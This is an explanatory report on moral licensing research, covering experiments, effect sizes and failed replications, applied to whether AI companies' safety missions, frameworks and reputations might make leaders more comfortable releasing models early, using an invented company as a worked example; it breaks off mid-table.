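# Moral licensing from safety credentials at AI companies

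## What moral licensing is and what counts as a safety credential

Moral licensing is the claim, from social psychology, that people who have done something good become more willing to act selfishly or dubiously afterwards. Researchers have looked for the effect in hiring, charitable giving, shopping and cheating. It is relevant to the companies that build the most advanced AI because some of them began as projects to make the technology safe and now compete to sell it.

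The head of an AI company with safety credentials, meaning its founding mission, published safety policy and reputation for care, might release a new model a month early when a rival is about to release one and investors want revenue. Whether this is licensing depends on what the same leader would have done under the same pressures without those credentials. If the leader would have waited, the credentials made the early release easier, which is licensing. If the leader would have released the model even sooner, or with fewer tests, the credentials made the leader more cautious. If the leader would have made the same decision, money and competition alone explain it.

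Moral licensing is easier to isolate in psychology experiments than in companies, because psychologists can compare volunteers who have a credential with similar volunteers who don't, while nobody can rerun a company's history without its safety credentials.

### Licensing and consistency

Cameron, Wilks and Nielsen (2021), in *Does helping now excuse cheating later?*, give an everyday example of licensing. Someone who often donates to charity feels less guilty about walking past a person asking for change, because the donations already show a generous character. In *Moral Self-Licensing*, a review of the early experiments, Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) write that people who feel secure in their own goodness worry less about feeling or looking immoral, and so do things they would otherwise avoid. Psychologists disagree about whether the good deed works more like a bank balance or a character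 reference.

The opposite pattern is moral consistency, in which one good act makes the next more likely. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann et al., 2024) cites a 1979 experiment by Foss and Dempsey. People who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to give blood than people whom nobody had asked to help. Salespeople and fundraisers call this the foot-in-the-door technique.

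Consistency and licensing both sound natural, so an observer can explain either outcome after the fact. If the charity donor gives the change, that looks like consistency, and if the donor walks past, it looks like licensing. Similarly, someone who has turned down several small bribes might feel entitled to accept a large one, or might want to protect a record of honesty. *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task* (Bahník and Vranka, 2022) tested both predictions about bribery with 297 participants and found no support for licensing.

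The donor story is also a weak example because the donor may never give money in the street, or may have had no coins that day. To call the refusal licensing, we have to know what the same person would have done without the donations.

### The basic experiment

Researchers test for moral licensing with two tasks in a row. One group first does, recalls or imagines something good, while a comparison group does something with no moral content. Everyone then gets a chance to behave well or badly. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average in everything except the first task.

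Merritt and colleagues describe the 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller that started the field. Participants played an employer choosing among five candidates for a consulting job. For some participants, the best-qualified candidate was African-American and the other four were White, and nearly everyone chose the African-American candidate. For the control group, all five were White, so choosing the best one gave no evidence about whether they were prejudiced. All the participants then imagined being the police chief of a small town whose White officers disliked Black colleagues, and said whether a job on that force suited a Black person better, a White person better, or both equally. Those who had chosen the African-American candidate leaned further towards a White officer than the control group did.

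The control group stands in for what the first group would have done without the earlier choice, so it has to be neutral. Many studies lack a neutral group. Suppose a researcher asks half the participants to recall a good deed and half to recall a bad one, then finds that the first half cheats more. The good memory may have loosened people's standards, or the bad memory may have made people feel guilty and behave better while the good memory had no effect. Comparing the two groups can't show which happened. Psychologists call such studies "donut" designs because the middle, neutral condition is missing, and the review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) concluded that they leave it unclear whether licensing occurred. For the same reason, when Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues re-ran a random sample of licensing studies in *Moral Licensing* (2024), they defined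 licensing strictly, requiring the good act to produce worse behaviour than a neutral baseline.

Cameron and colleagues tested moral licensing in 96 children aged four and five, using three groups. Each child played games beside a puppet. In one group, the puppet was missing two puzzle pieces and the child had two to spare, so almost every child helped. In another, the child had no spares and helping meant giving up a sticker, so most refused. In the neutral group, the puppet needed nothing. The experimenter then explained that the child could win more stickers by throwing balls into baskets, but that stepping over a line was cheating, and left the child alone while watching through a one-way mirror. The helpers and the refusers each cheated 11.4 times on average, and the neutral group 13.3 times. If helping had licensed cheating, the helpers should have cheated most. The differences were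 small enough to be easily explained by chance, so this is a null result. It may also be a weak test, because some of the helpers seemed to think they were correcting the experimenter's mistake rather than doing a good deed.

### What an effect size means

A gap of two cheats sounds like something or nothing depending on how much children differ anyway. An effect size takes care of this. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

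d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

In the puppet experiment, the helpers and the neutral group differed by 1.93 cheats, with a standard deviation of about 12.15. This gives a d of roughly 0.16, in the direction of consistency. *Statistical Thinking for the 21st Century* (Poldrack, 2020) reproduces a scale on which a d under 0.2 is negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 is small and 0.5 to 0.8 is medium. Many papers instead report Hedges' g, which corrects d for small samples and is interpreted the same way.

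An effect size is more intuitive when expressed as the chance that a random person from the first group scores higher than a random person from the second. With no effect, the chance is 50 per cent. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) gives 57 per cent for a d of 0.25 and about 62 per cent for a d of 0.42, which is also close to the height difference between 13-year-old American girls and 18-year-old women.

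*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) pooled the studies then available and found an average d of 0.31. With an effect of that size, a person who had just done a good deed would behave worse than a person who hadn't about 59 times in 100. Later replications mostly failed, and corrections for publication bias (the tendency to publish positive results more readily than null ones) shrank the average towards zero.

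Comparison groups may matter here too. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a later meta-analysis of 115 experiments, found an effect of 0.14 against neutral groups and 0.26 against groups that had started with something bad, before any correction for publication bias. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if guilt accounts for part of the effect measured in donut studies.

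Even an effect of 0.31 is too small to see in a single case. A study would need roughly 165 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, each with one chief executive, and nobody assigns their missions at random. A laboratory average therefore cannot show whether a particular leader's decision resulted from moral licensing, and at best can help readers judge how seriously to take that possibility.

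### Three kinds of safety credential

In the experiments, the good deed is something small that the participant did a few minutes earlier. At an AI company, it is usually older and larger, and often someone else did it. In this report, a safety credential is anything that lets the company's people see themselves, or lets outsiders see them, as careful about safety.

One safety credential is a company's founding mission. In 2018 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted a charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that its primary duty would be to humanity, and that it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding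 within two years. But the charter also contains a reason to press ahead. OpenAI argued that to influence how AGI affects society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is an early form of the mission argument, which holds that a careful company has to succeed commercially to make AI development safer.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a different sort of founding credential. A group of people who had left OpenAI, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, started it in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose, so its founders can point to something they did as well as something they wrote. An engineer who joined five years later has that credential only by belonging to the company. OpenAI's charter likewise belongs most directly to the people who shaped it and more loosely to the whole company. Whether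 a company's record can license an employee who had no part in it is a separate question, which psychologists study as vicarious licensing.

Some early experiments suggest that a promise can have a licensing effect before anyone has acted on it. Merritt and colleagues describe one by Khan and Dhar in which participants imagined agreeing to help another student for a few hours, and then gave less of their two-dollar payment to charity than a control group did. In another, by Tanner and Carlson, people who first said how likely they would be to donate blood in an ideal world then gave much lower estimates for the real one. These are single studies from a literature with a poor replication record, but if licensing exists, a charter could trigger it.

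A company may keep its safety credential even after its mission statement changes. Fortune (2026) found in OpenAI's filings that in 2016 and 2017 the company wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", without any need to generate financial return. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, the management scholar Ebrahim noted that the filing released in November 2025 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement. He told Fortune he worries that boards are hard to hold accountable for safety when their mission does not mention it. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman, published five new guiding principles. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, they also serve as a rationale for some of the company's unusual business moves. A statement of values can justify business decisions in this way even if its author sincerely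 holds those values.

The second credential is a published safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, which are broadly similar. In each, the company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, describes how it will test for them, and sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place once a model reaches a given level. The whole company holds this credential, but not equally. Current leaders approve the framework and can cite it when they announce a release, and the staff who write and run the tests have the best claim to have done something careful.

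Unlike a mission, a safety framework is a rule as well as a credential, so a leader without one would lack both a constraint and a source of reassurance. If a company with a framework behaves better than one without, the rule may have improved its behavior, while the reassurance it gave the leader may have made that behavior worse without anyone noticing.

The third credential is a public reputation, which depends on what other people believe. The clearest example is Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded laboratory. The company holds this reputation collectively, but individuals can carry some of it with them, as when a well-known safety researcher joins a new employer. Companies' efforts to build their reputations can be measured. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and related words appeared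 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" and related words never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are raw counts, so part of the rise may only reflect more publishing, and they measure how OpenAI presents itself, not what readers believe. Wilfley and colleagues connect such language to ethics-washing, the use of ethical talk as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. Moral licensing can occur without any pretence, since a leader who sincerely supports the safety policy could still rely on it too heavily.

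A company's reputation and mission also attract recruits, customers and investors, and a company with more of these may well move faster. That would be an effect of the credential but not licensing, which has to work through how people judge themselves or expect others to judge them. The opening question therefore includes the condition that money and rivals stay the same.

### Comfortable choices and justified ones

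A commercially driven decision can still be right. A company may release a model to keep up with a competitor, after adequate tests, and do some good. Experimenters mostly avoid the difficulty of judging whether a decision was wrong by choosing outcomes that almost anyone can rank, such as cheating at a game. But Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that even the police-force question was ambiguous, since a preference for a White officer might reflect either prejudice or concern about sending a Black officer into a hostile workplace.

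They also suggest that a licence can be useful. The owner of a failing business may be unable to face dismissing anyone, although refusing would bankrupt the firm and put every employee out of work. An owner who feels secure in their own decency might manage to make the painful choice. Leaders of AI companies could make the same argument for releasing an imperfect model, and sometimes they could be right.

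Licensing concerns how comfortable a choice feels, particularly how much risk a person will accept before feeling uncomfortable. Whether the choice was justified depends on the risks, the tests and the likely behaviour of rivals. The mission argument has to be judged on that kind of evidence too. Even if the argument is sound, a leader with a good safety record might accept it on weaker evidence than a leader without one would demand.

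## How a good record might loosen later conduct or hold it steady

Psychologists have proposed several ways a good record could make people more comfortable with a doubtful choice, and several conditions under which it should make them more careful instead. One decision at an invented company can show where these ideas conflict.

Suppose an AI company called Alder has published a safety framework that its chief executive helped to write. Under the framework, Alder normally spends four weeks testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, but the chief executive can make exceptions. Two weeks into the latest tests, the staff have found nothing alarming, and a rival announces that it will launch on Thursday. The chief executive can release Alder's model this week and finish the tests afterwards, or wait.

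Suppose a company called Birch has an equally capable model, the same rival and the same half-finished tests, but no framework and no reputation for care. Licensing would make Alder more willing than Birch to release on Thursday, while consistency would make Alder more inclined to wait.

The experiments that introduced these ideas were mostly small. Other researchers have since repeated many of them, often without finding the effect, so the original results are more useful for explaining the theories than as evidence for them.

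### Moral credentials

A good record can serve as evidence about a person's motives. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) noted that many people worry about being or seeming prejudiced, so they avoid choices that prejudice might explain, even when they have another reason for them. Someone who has already shown a lack of prejudice should worry less and speak more freely. Monin and Miller called that earlier evidence a moral credential.

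In their first experiment, 200 Princeton students filled in a short survey. Some marked five sexist statements as right or wrong, such as "Most women are not really smart". Others saw the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a control group saw no statements. Everyone then imagined managing a cement company that needed someone to negotiate with building contractors, and rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better. On a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better for a man, men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, against 4.6 for men in the control group. Women's answers barely changed, perhaps because the statements insulted them.

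Monin and Miller also tested whether just reading sexist statements makes men more sexist. They asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without agreeing or disagreeing, and found no such effect. The effect apparently depended on men rejecting the statements.

The police-force experiment, the second in the series, had 132 participants, half of whom did a version about women that ended with the cement-company job. Students who had the chance to pick a woman or an African American for the consulting job later averaged 4.8, leaning towards a man or a White officer, while those who had chosen among White men averaged 4.4. The credential was weak, since the winning candidate had the best grades and was the obvious choice. Monin and Miller compared it to tokenism, in which an organisation points to its few minority employees as proof that it is fair.

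A credential of this kind only removes a worry that was holding someone back; it doesn't give them a new reason to act. Both chief executives in the example want to release on Thursday for the same commercial reasons, and both wonder whether that would be reckless. Alder's, unlike Birch's, can think of the framework and conclude that reckless people don't write such documents, so stopping at two weeks must be a sensible judgement about a low-risk model.

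This reasoning applies only when the record is relevant to the later conduct. *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered retest of the hiring experiment, was designed to test whether a credential works better within its own domain, for example whether evidence that someone isn't sexist excuses a doubtful remark about women more easily than one about race. By the same logic, Alder's framework could make an early release look careful in a way that a large gift to a children's hospital could not.

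Moral licensing also seems to require an act of one's own. Merritt and colleagues describe experiments that Effron, Cameron and Monin ran around the 2008 US election. Obama supporters who had first been given a chance to endorse him said a police job suited a White officer better, while supporters without that chance said it suited both races equally. Endorsing John Kerry, a White Democrat, had no such effect, and neither did identifying Obama as the younger of two candidates. So neither expressing a political preference nor thinking about a successful Black politician was enough.

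### Moral credits

Alternatively, people may keep something like a bank balance of good deeds, as the psychologist Nisan proposed in 1990, before anyone had written about credentials. A good deed raises their opinion of themselves above the level at which they feel comfortably moral, so they can then do something bad without falling below it. They know the act is bad but feel that their good deeds allow it.

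Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) tested this with a writing exercise in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*. Blanken and colleagues (2014) obtained the original questionnaire and described the procedure in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*. Participants, who believed the study was about handwriting, copied out nine words four times each and thought about each one for a few seconds. One group had flattering words such as "fair" and "kind", another had words such as "selfish" and "mean", and a third had neutral words. Everyone then wrote a short story about themselves using all nine words, answered some filler questions, and got a chance to give money to charity.

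People who had written about their good traits gave one fifth as much as people who had written about their bad ones, but guilt in the second group could account for much of that gap. The first group gave 0.62 standard deviations less than a neutral group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 1.35. The experiment had only 46 participants, so its result was compatible with a very large licensing effect or with none.

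In a follow-up, participants wrote either about themselves or about someone they knew. Whether the words were good or bad affected donations only when people wrote about themselves, so just having moral words in mind did not explain the result. Another experiment replaced the donation with a decision closer to Alder's. Participants imagined managing a factory whose competitors had all agreed to run costly pollution filters 60 per cent of the time, and said how much of the time they would run their own. Those who had written about their good traits ran the filters less than the neutral group did, by 0.59 standard deviations, though the interval again included zero.

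*Do green products make us better people?* (Mazar and Zhong, 2010) tested whether doing good in one part of life can lead people to behave worse in an unrelated part. Participants shopped from a selection of mostly environmentally friendly or mostly conventional products. They then did a task in which wrong answers could earn them more money, and paid themselves from the experimenter's cash. The green shoppers gave more deliberately wrong answers and took more money than they had won. Yet people who only looked at the green products, and so had no purchase to credit themselves with, behaved more generously than people who had looked at conventional ones.

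Credentials do not explain this cheating well, because buying an energy-efficient light bulb gives no reason to think that taking extra money is honest. But the purchase might make someone feel they had been good enough for one day.

If credits are at work, Alder's chief executive sees the early release as a lapse, much as Birch's does, but feels entitled to it because the framework took months of staff time and lost the company revenue. The gift to the children's hospital could now add to that sense of entitlement.

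People may even take moral credit for good acts they only plan to do. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and Dhar in which people chose a free film to rent. They were more likely to choose something lowbrow if they expected to choose again a week later, presumably because they meant to pick something worthier next time. Cascio and Plant found, in a study whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *the dark side*, that people who expected to do good later were more willing to show prejudice now. Alder's plan to finish the tests after the launch is a promise of this sort. It has some safety value if the staff keep it, but it could also make them more comfortable with the release whether or not they keep it.

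### Telling credits from credentials

Merritt and colleagues suggested two ways to tell which process is operating. Researchers can ask people how bad the act was, since credentials change a person's opinion of the act and credits do not. They can also watch what people do next, because credits run out. The table applies these tests to Alder, along with later ideas about hypocrisy that Ferguson and colleagues summarise.

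| | Moral credentials | Moral credits |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's view of releasing on Thursday | A sound decision by a careful company | A lapse that the company has earned |
| Good acts that could help | Work on AI safety | Any good work, including charity |
| Feelings afterwards | No worse than before | Somewhat worse |
| The next launch | Just as likely to be early | More careful, until the balance recovers |
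| If the framework flatly forbids early release | No licence, because the breach is obvious | No licence for the release, because it would be hypocritical, but perhaps one for a misdeed unrelated to safety |

For a company, the most important prediction is about its next launch. If its safety framework earns moral credits, the company would lapse occasionally and take extra care between lapses. If the framework works as a credential, it could excuse every early release without being used up, as long as each release was open to a charitable reading. But a run of early releases wouldn't prove that credentials were responsible, because constant competitive pressure would produce the same run without any moral licensing.

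Merritt and colleagues thought that both processes were probably real, and that credentials were more likely to operate when the good act and the doubtful one concern the same issue. Alder's decision could involve both, since the chief executive might think the release mostly sensible and also feel that the company had earned some leeway.

The order of events can also mislead an observer. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first tried to show that they weren't racist. Similarly, Alder's chief executive might decide in the spring to rush the model out, and that plan might prompt the company to publish a new safety report in the summer. An observer who saw only the report and then the release could think the first had led to the second. The report might still make the chief executive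 more comfortable on release day, but it would have influenced the decision less than the sequence suggests.

### Taking a licence from colleagues

Most people at Alder did not help write the framework. A series of experiments published in 2011 introduced vicarious licensing, in which people feel freer to act badly because members of their group have acted well. In one, participants who heard that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to say that a job suited White people better than African Americans. In another, participants who learned that members of their group had picked a Hispanic applicant in an earlier task then rated a Hispanic applicant lower for a job stereotypically associated with White people. Later experiments in the series suggested that the group's good behaviour had raised participants' opinion of their own morality, and that the effect was stronger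 in people who identified with the group.

Closeness also seemed to matter in environmental behaviour. Meijers et al. (2018) found that people took more licence from someone else's green behaviour when they felt close to that person. They did not find a matching effect for bad behaviour, in which people would make up for someone else's misdeeds.

Suppose Alder asks an engineer who joined last month to confirm that the remaining tests can wait. The engineer may be proud to work for a careful company and so feel like a careful person. A contractor doing the same job, who thinks of Alder as just another client, should feel little of this. Vicarious licensing therefore predicts that the staff who most admire the company's safety mission could be the most relaxed about an exception. If identifying with the mission simply made people want to uphold it, one would expect those staff to be the least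 relaxed.

The engineer might also agree for a reason unrelated to licensing. Alder has a strong safety team, and the engineer may assume that the team would have noticed a serious problem by the second week. That belief about risk might be correct. To separate this explanation from licensing, a researcher would have to tell the engineer plainly how much the finished tests had covered and see whether the company's reputation still affected the decision.

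### Feeling moral and looking moral

People might want a good record so they can think well of themselves or so others will think well of them. Either motive could lead Alder to release the model on Thursday, but the two affect acts that nobody sees differently.

If the motive is self-image, a good record can affect conduct without an audience. Alder's chief executive knows about the framework and can take comfort from it in private. If the motive is reputation, a good record helps because other people will judge the next act more kindly, or because the person expects them to. When nobody will find out, the person doesn't need that leniency, so the record should not make their conduct worse, though they might still behave badly for other reasons.

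Monin and Miller tried to separate the motives in their third experiment, with 30 students. Some did both hiring tasks for the same experimenter. For others, a second experimenter came in after the first task and presented the police-force question as his own questionnaire. Those students believed he knew nothing about their earlier choice. Their average preference for a White officer was 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 among students who had a single experimenter, and above the 4.2 among students without a credential. Monin and Miller therefore concluded that the credential worked at least partly by reassuring the students themselves.

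With about ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the audiences. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* describes it as underpowered, and as the only study that had tested the reputation motive in this way. Merritt and colleagues raised the further problem that people acting in private may still imagine what others would think if they knew the whole story. A student alone with the second experimenter could have been preparing to defend themselves by pointing out that they had chosen the Black candidate earlier.

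Another experiment by Khan and Dhar gives better evidence for the self-image explanation. People who imagined doing something altruistic rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and were then more likely to choose a luxury over a necessity. The change in self-ratings statistically accounted for the change in choices. The result isn't conclusive, because people who feel more compassionate may also expect others to see them that way.

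Experiments that varied whether people were observed have given conflicting results. Ferguson and colleagues cite a study by Kristofferson and others that found licensing only when both the good act and the later one were public, and consistency when the good act was private. Greene and Low found licensing only when the later misdeed was private. A meta-analysis comparing observed and unobserved acts has since given more support to reputation as an explanation for licensing.

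Suppose Alder's chief executive leaves the public release date alone but cuts one internal test from five days to two. Customers, journalists and regulators will never hear of it. On the self-image view, the framework makes this cut easier, just as it makes an early release easier. On the reputation view, the framework matters only for the announced release, where Alder can publish its partial results and rely on its good name. But few decisions at a company are completely hidden. The staff running the test would notice the missing three days, so the two views make clearly different predictions only if the chief executive cares very little about the staff's opinion.

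### When a good act makes the next one more likely

A common explanation for consistency is self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what sort of person they are partly from what they have done. Someone who gives to charity concludes that they are generous and acts accordingly. Ferguson and colleagues point out that this is close to the reasoning behind moral credentials but leads to the opposite result. Alder's chief executive could look at the framework, think "we are a careful company", and then either trust a quick decision to release or decide that careful companies wait.

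Experiments with very similar set-ups have produced opposite results. Aquino and colleagues had participants write about their moral traits, as Sachdeva did, and found that this made them more generous. Young, Chakroff and Tom (2012) asked participants to recall good deeds, bad deeds or recent conversations before inviting them to donate, and those who recalled good deeds gave the most. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that determine which result occurs, and *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* organises their proposals. It also reports a serious gap in the evidence, as hardly any single study has found significant consistency under one condition and significant licensing under another. Most found only that the condition changed the result, which could happen even if one of the two effects did not exist.

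A good deed that requires sacrifice is better evidence of good character than an easy one, so self-perception theory predicts more consistency after a sacrifice. The behavioural economist Alex Imas studied this with Gneezy and others in 2012. According to UK Fundraising's *Easy ‘prosocial’ acts give people license*, he later told fundraisers that good acts requiring little sacrifice could give people a moral licence to avoid larger contributions. If Alder had held back a profitable model for two months and lost customers over it, its chief executive would have strong evidence of being someone who waits. Publishing a framework before any competitor threatened the company would be weaker evidence.

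The bank-balance idea implies the opposite, because a large sacrifice should earn more credit than a small one and so license more. In National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat*, Sachdeva suggests that as good acts such as recycling become routine, they seem less of a sacrifice and the potential for licensing fades. If Alder had delayed that earlier model, self-perception theory would predict another delay this week, while the bank-balance idea could predict that the chief executive feels the company has sacrificed enough.

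People may keep behaving well when they think abstractly about the values behind a good deed, but allow themselves to behave worse when they think concretely about what they did. Conway and Peetz tested this in 2012 by asking people to recall good or bad behaviour from the recent or distant past, since distant events tend to come to mind more abstractly. After recent memories, people who recalled good behaviour gave less to charity than those who recalled bad behaviour. After distant memories, they gave more. Because the study compared good memories with bad ones, guilt might explain the difference, and Rotella and Barclay (2020), in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, did not reproduce the licensing result.

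This would make the agenda of Wednesday's meeting at Alder important. The executives may feel they have done plenty if it opens with a list of the tests the staff have passed, but if it opens with why the company tests models for help with biological weapons, they may find it harder to leave two weeks of those tests undone. It is hard to decide beforehand which reminders count as concrete. Young and colleagues asked people to recall particular good deeds, which sounds concrete, and still found more generosity.

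**Commitment and progress.** Merritt and colleagues describe research by Fishbach and Dhar on students preparing for an exam. Students who saw an evening's study as a sign of their commitment to the exam went on to study more, while those who saw it as progress felt free to go out with friends. Being given a label may have a similar effect to feeling committed. In a 1975 experiment by Miller, Brickman and Bolen, children whose teachers repeatedly called them tidy dropped less litter than children who were told they ought to be tidy.

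Whether a good record loosens later conduct or holds it steady may also depend on how much people already cared about the goal. In another of the Obama experiments, Democrats endorsed either Obama or Kerry and then divided money between an organisation serving a White community and one serving a Black community. Participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice gave more to the White organisation after endorsing Obama. Those who scored lower tended to give more to the Black organisation, although that result was only marginally significant.

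The same framework could therefore affect people at Alder differently. A researcher who joined because of the risks might take it as a commitment and argue for waiting, while a sales director who never cared much about testing might see two completed weeks of it as good progress. If both effects were equally strong, a survey of the whole company would show no average change in willingness to release, even though the framework had changed nearly everyone's view. The outcome would then depend more on who makes the final decision than on how the average employee feels.

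People find it easier to take a moral licence when the later act is ambiguous, meaning that it could have an innocent explanation. Monin and Miller cite a 1979 study by Snyder and colleagues in which participants chose between two seats, each facing a screen. A disabled person was already sitting in one of them. Participants felt free to avoid that person only when the screens showed different films, because their taste in films could then explain the choice. In *Moral Credentialing and the Rationalization of Misconduct* (Brown, Tamborski and colleagues, 2011), participants who had first shown their good character cheated more on a maths task when they could easily explain the cheating away. When they couldn't, their earlier good behaviour made almost no difference. Ferguson and colleagues found no other experiment that had directly varied how ambiguous people's own later behaviour was.

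Alder's early release is ambiguous because the framework contains the word "normally", the first two weeks of tests went well, and a rival's launch is a respectable business reason to hurry. If the framework instead read "Alder will not release any model before all four weeks of tests are complete", releasing on Thursday would plainly break a promise the chief executive had helped to write. Licensing should then be much weaker, and the wish to live up to the framework stronger, though some of the restraint would come from the rule itself. Because companies write their own frameworks, Alder's chief executive was able to choose the word "normally" long before the rival announced its launch, and could replace it before the next rival launch.

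## What replications and meta-analyses found

Some of the best-known licensing experiments had fewer than 20 people in each group, which is too few to tell a modest effect from chance. Since 2014 several teams have repeated such experiments with larger samples, and most found no licensing. Meta-analyses show a small average licensing effect, but it shrinks, in some analyses to nothing, after correction for unpublished null results.

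### How many people a test needs

A retest that finds nothing is informative only if it was large enough to find something. Researchers call the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect its power, and they usually aim for 80 per cent. They count a difference as statistically significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

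n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power target. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In Monin and Miller's first experiment, men who judged statements about "most women" differed from men who judged statements about "some women" by d = 0.87. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 21 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.31, the average in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, takes about 163 per group, and detecting one of 0.15 takes about 698.

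Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin had between 14 and 17 people per group in their writing experiments. If the true effect were 0.31, an experiment with 15 per group would detect it about one time in eight. When it did, it would exaggerate the effect, because with so few people only a difference above roughly 0.75 is significant.

### Direct retests

A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken and colleagues repeated Sachdeva's writing task in a laboratory with Dutch students, using 105 for the version that ended with a pledge to charity and 150 for the version about pollution filters. Neither group showed licensing. Blanken and colleagues planned both samples for 95 per cent power, but that seems to refer to the overall difference among the good-trait, bad-trait and neutral groups. The comparison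 that matters here is between people who wrote about their good traits and people who used neutral words. For that comparison, the chance of detecting the original effect was closer to 75 per cent in the first retest and 83 per cent in the second.

Their third attempt was a stronger test, with 940 American participants recruited online and about a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.26. People who had written about their good traits gave about as much as the neutral group, while those who had written about their bad traits gave more than either. Without the neutral group, the gap between the good-trait and bad-trait groups would have looked like licensing. Combining the three retests with Sachdeva's two original experiments gave an average effect of 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

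The retests may have found no licensing partly because around half the participants in each one ignored the instructions and wrote about somebody else, or wrote that they were not particularly kind. But the students who did write about their own good traits showed no licensing either.

The largest retest did find an effect. For *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated ten psychology experiments at 20 universities and online, mainly to see whether results change over a semester. In the licensing experiment, 3,134 people judged the statements about "most women" or "some women" and then rated whether the cement-company job suited a man or a woman. The "most women" group averaged 4.44 and the "some women" group 4.31, a d of about 0.15.

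The effect in the retest was about a quarter of the original size. In the original study, the averages for men and women together were 4.8 and 4.3, a gap of half a point. The original figure of 0.87 was for men only, so comparing it with the retest's 0.15 would be misleading.

Ebersole and colleagues had planned to test whether the credential affects men more than women, as it had in the original study, and found that it did not. They added the simpler comparison between the two groups after seeing the overall results. *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), a commentary from the original side, points out that the theory had predicted only a difference between the two groups, and that the difference between men and women had been a surprise. The simpler result is too strong to dismiss as chance, even allowing for the late choice of test. But the retest left out the group that saw no statements,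 so it can't show whether rejecting the "most women" statements loosened people's standards or the "some women" statements made people more careful.

Other retests found no moral licensing. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) found none in a set of studies with 1,274 people, as reported in Kuper and Bott's *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019). *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021), a preregistered replication, tested whether one green act makes people less likely to do another and found no evidence that it does. Rotella and Barclay's 2020 online experiment found neither licensing after people recalled good deeds nor extra generosity after they recalled bad ones.

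In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) retested Monin and Miller's second experiment, the one with the consulting job and the police force. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. The final sample was 932 Americans recruited online. In the race scenario, people who had been able to choose a Black candidate were no more inclined towards a White officer than the control group was (d between 0.02 and 0.08). In the gender scenario, people who had been able to choose a woman then leaned less towards a man than the control group did (d between −0.50 and −0.38), a sizeable effect in the direction of consistency rather than licensing.

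The results are ranges because Xiao and colleagues analysed the data with and without participants who preferred a woman or a Black candidate for the second job. In their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #185*, a letter to the reviewers, they argued that such a preference isn't clearly more moral than having no preference, so including those participants makes the test less clear. They included them in one version because Monin and Miller had. They also found no sign that a credential about race works better for race than for gender, as the credentials theory predicts it should.

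Xiao and colleagues discussed possible reasons in a second letter, *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter #726*. The original result may have been a false positive, or the task may have stopped working. Around 2001, students who picked the outstanding Black or female candidate may have felt they were choosing that person despite the candidate's race or sex. After years of argument about affirmative action, later participants may have felt they were choosing the candidate because of race or sex, so the choice didn't prove they were fair. They might then have tried to show in the second task that sex didn't matter to them. That could explain the reversal for gender, but the study had no data to test it.

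### A random sample of the literature

Donnelly and colleagues replicated randomly chosen licensing experiments instead of famous ones, which researchers usually choose but which may be unusually good or unusually lucky. They started with 224 articles, made up of licensing papers covered by two earlier reviews and papers that had cited one of those reviews. Pairs of researchers then looked for experiments that tried to produce licensing and could run online, which left about 110 studies from 53 papers. Twenty-two doctoral students on an open-science course each replicated one study, with a partner who piloted the survey and rechecked the analysis. The samples were 2.5 times as large as the originals.

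The team dropped one study from the main analysis because its materials had changed meaning over time. Some of the others contained two separate predictions, so the audit ended up with 25 findings:

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
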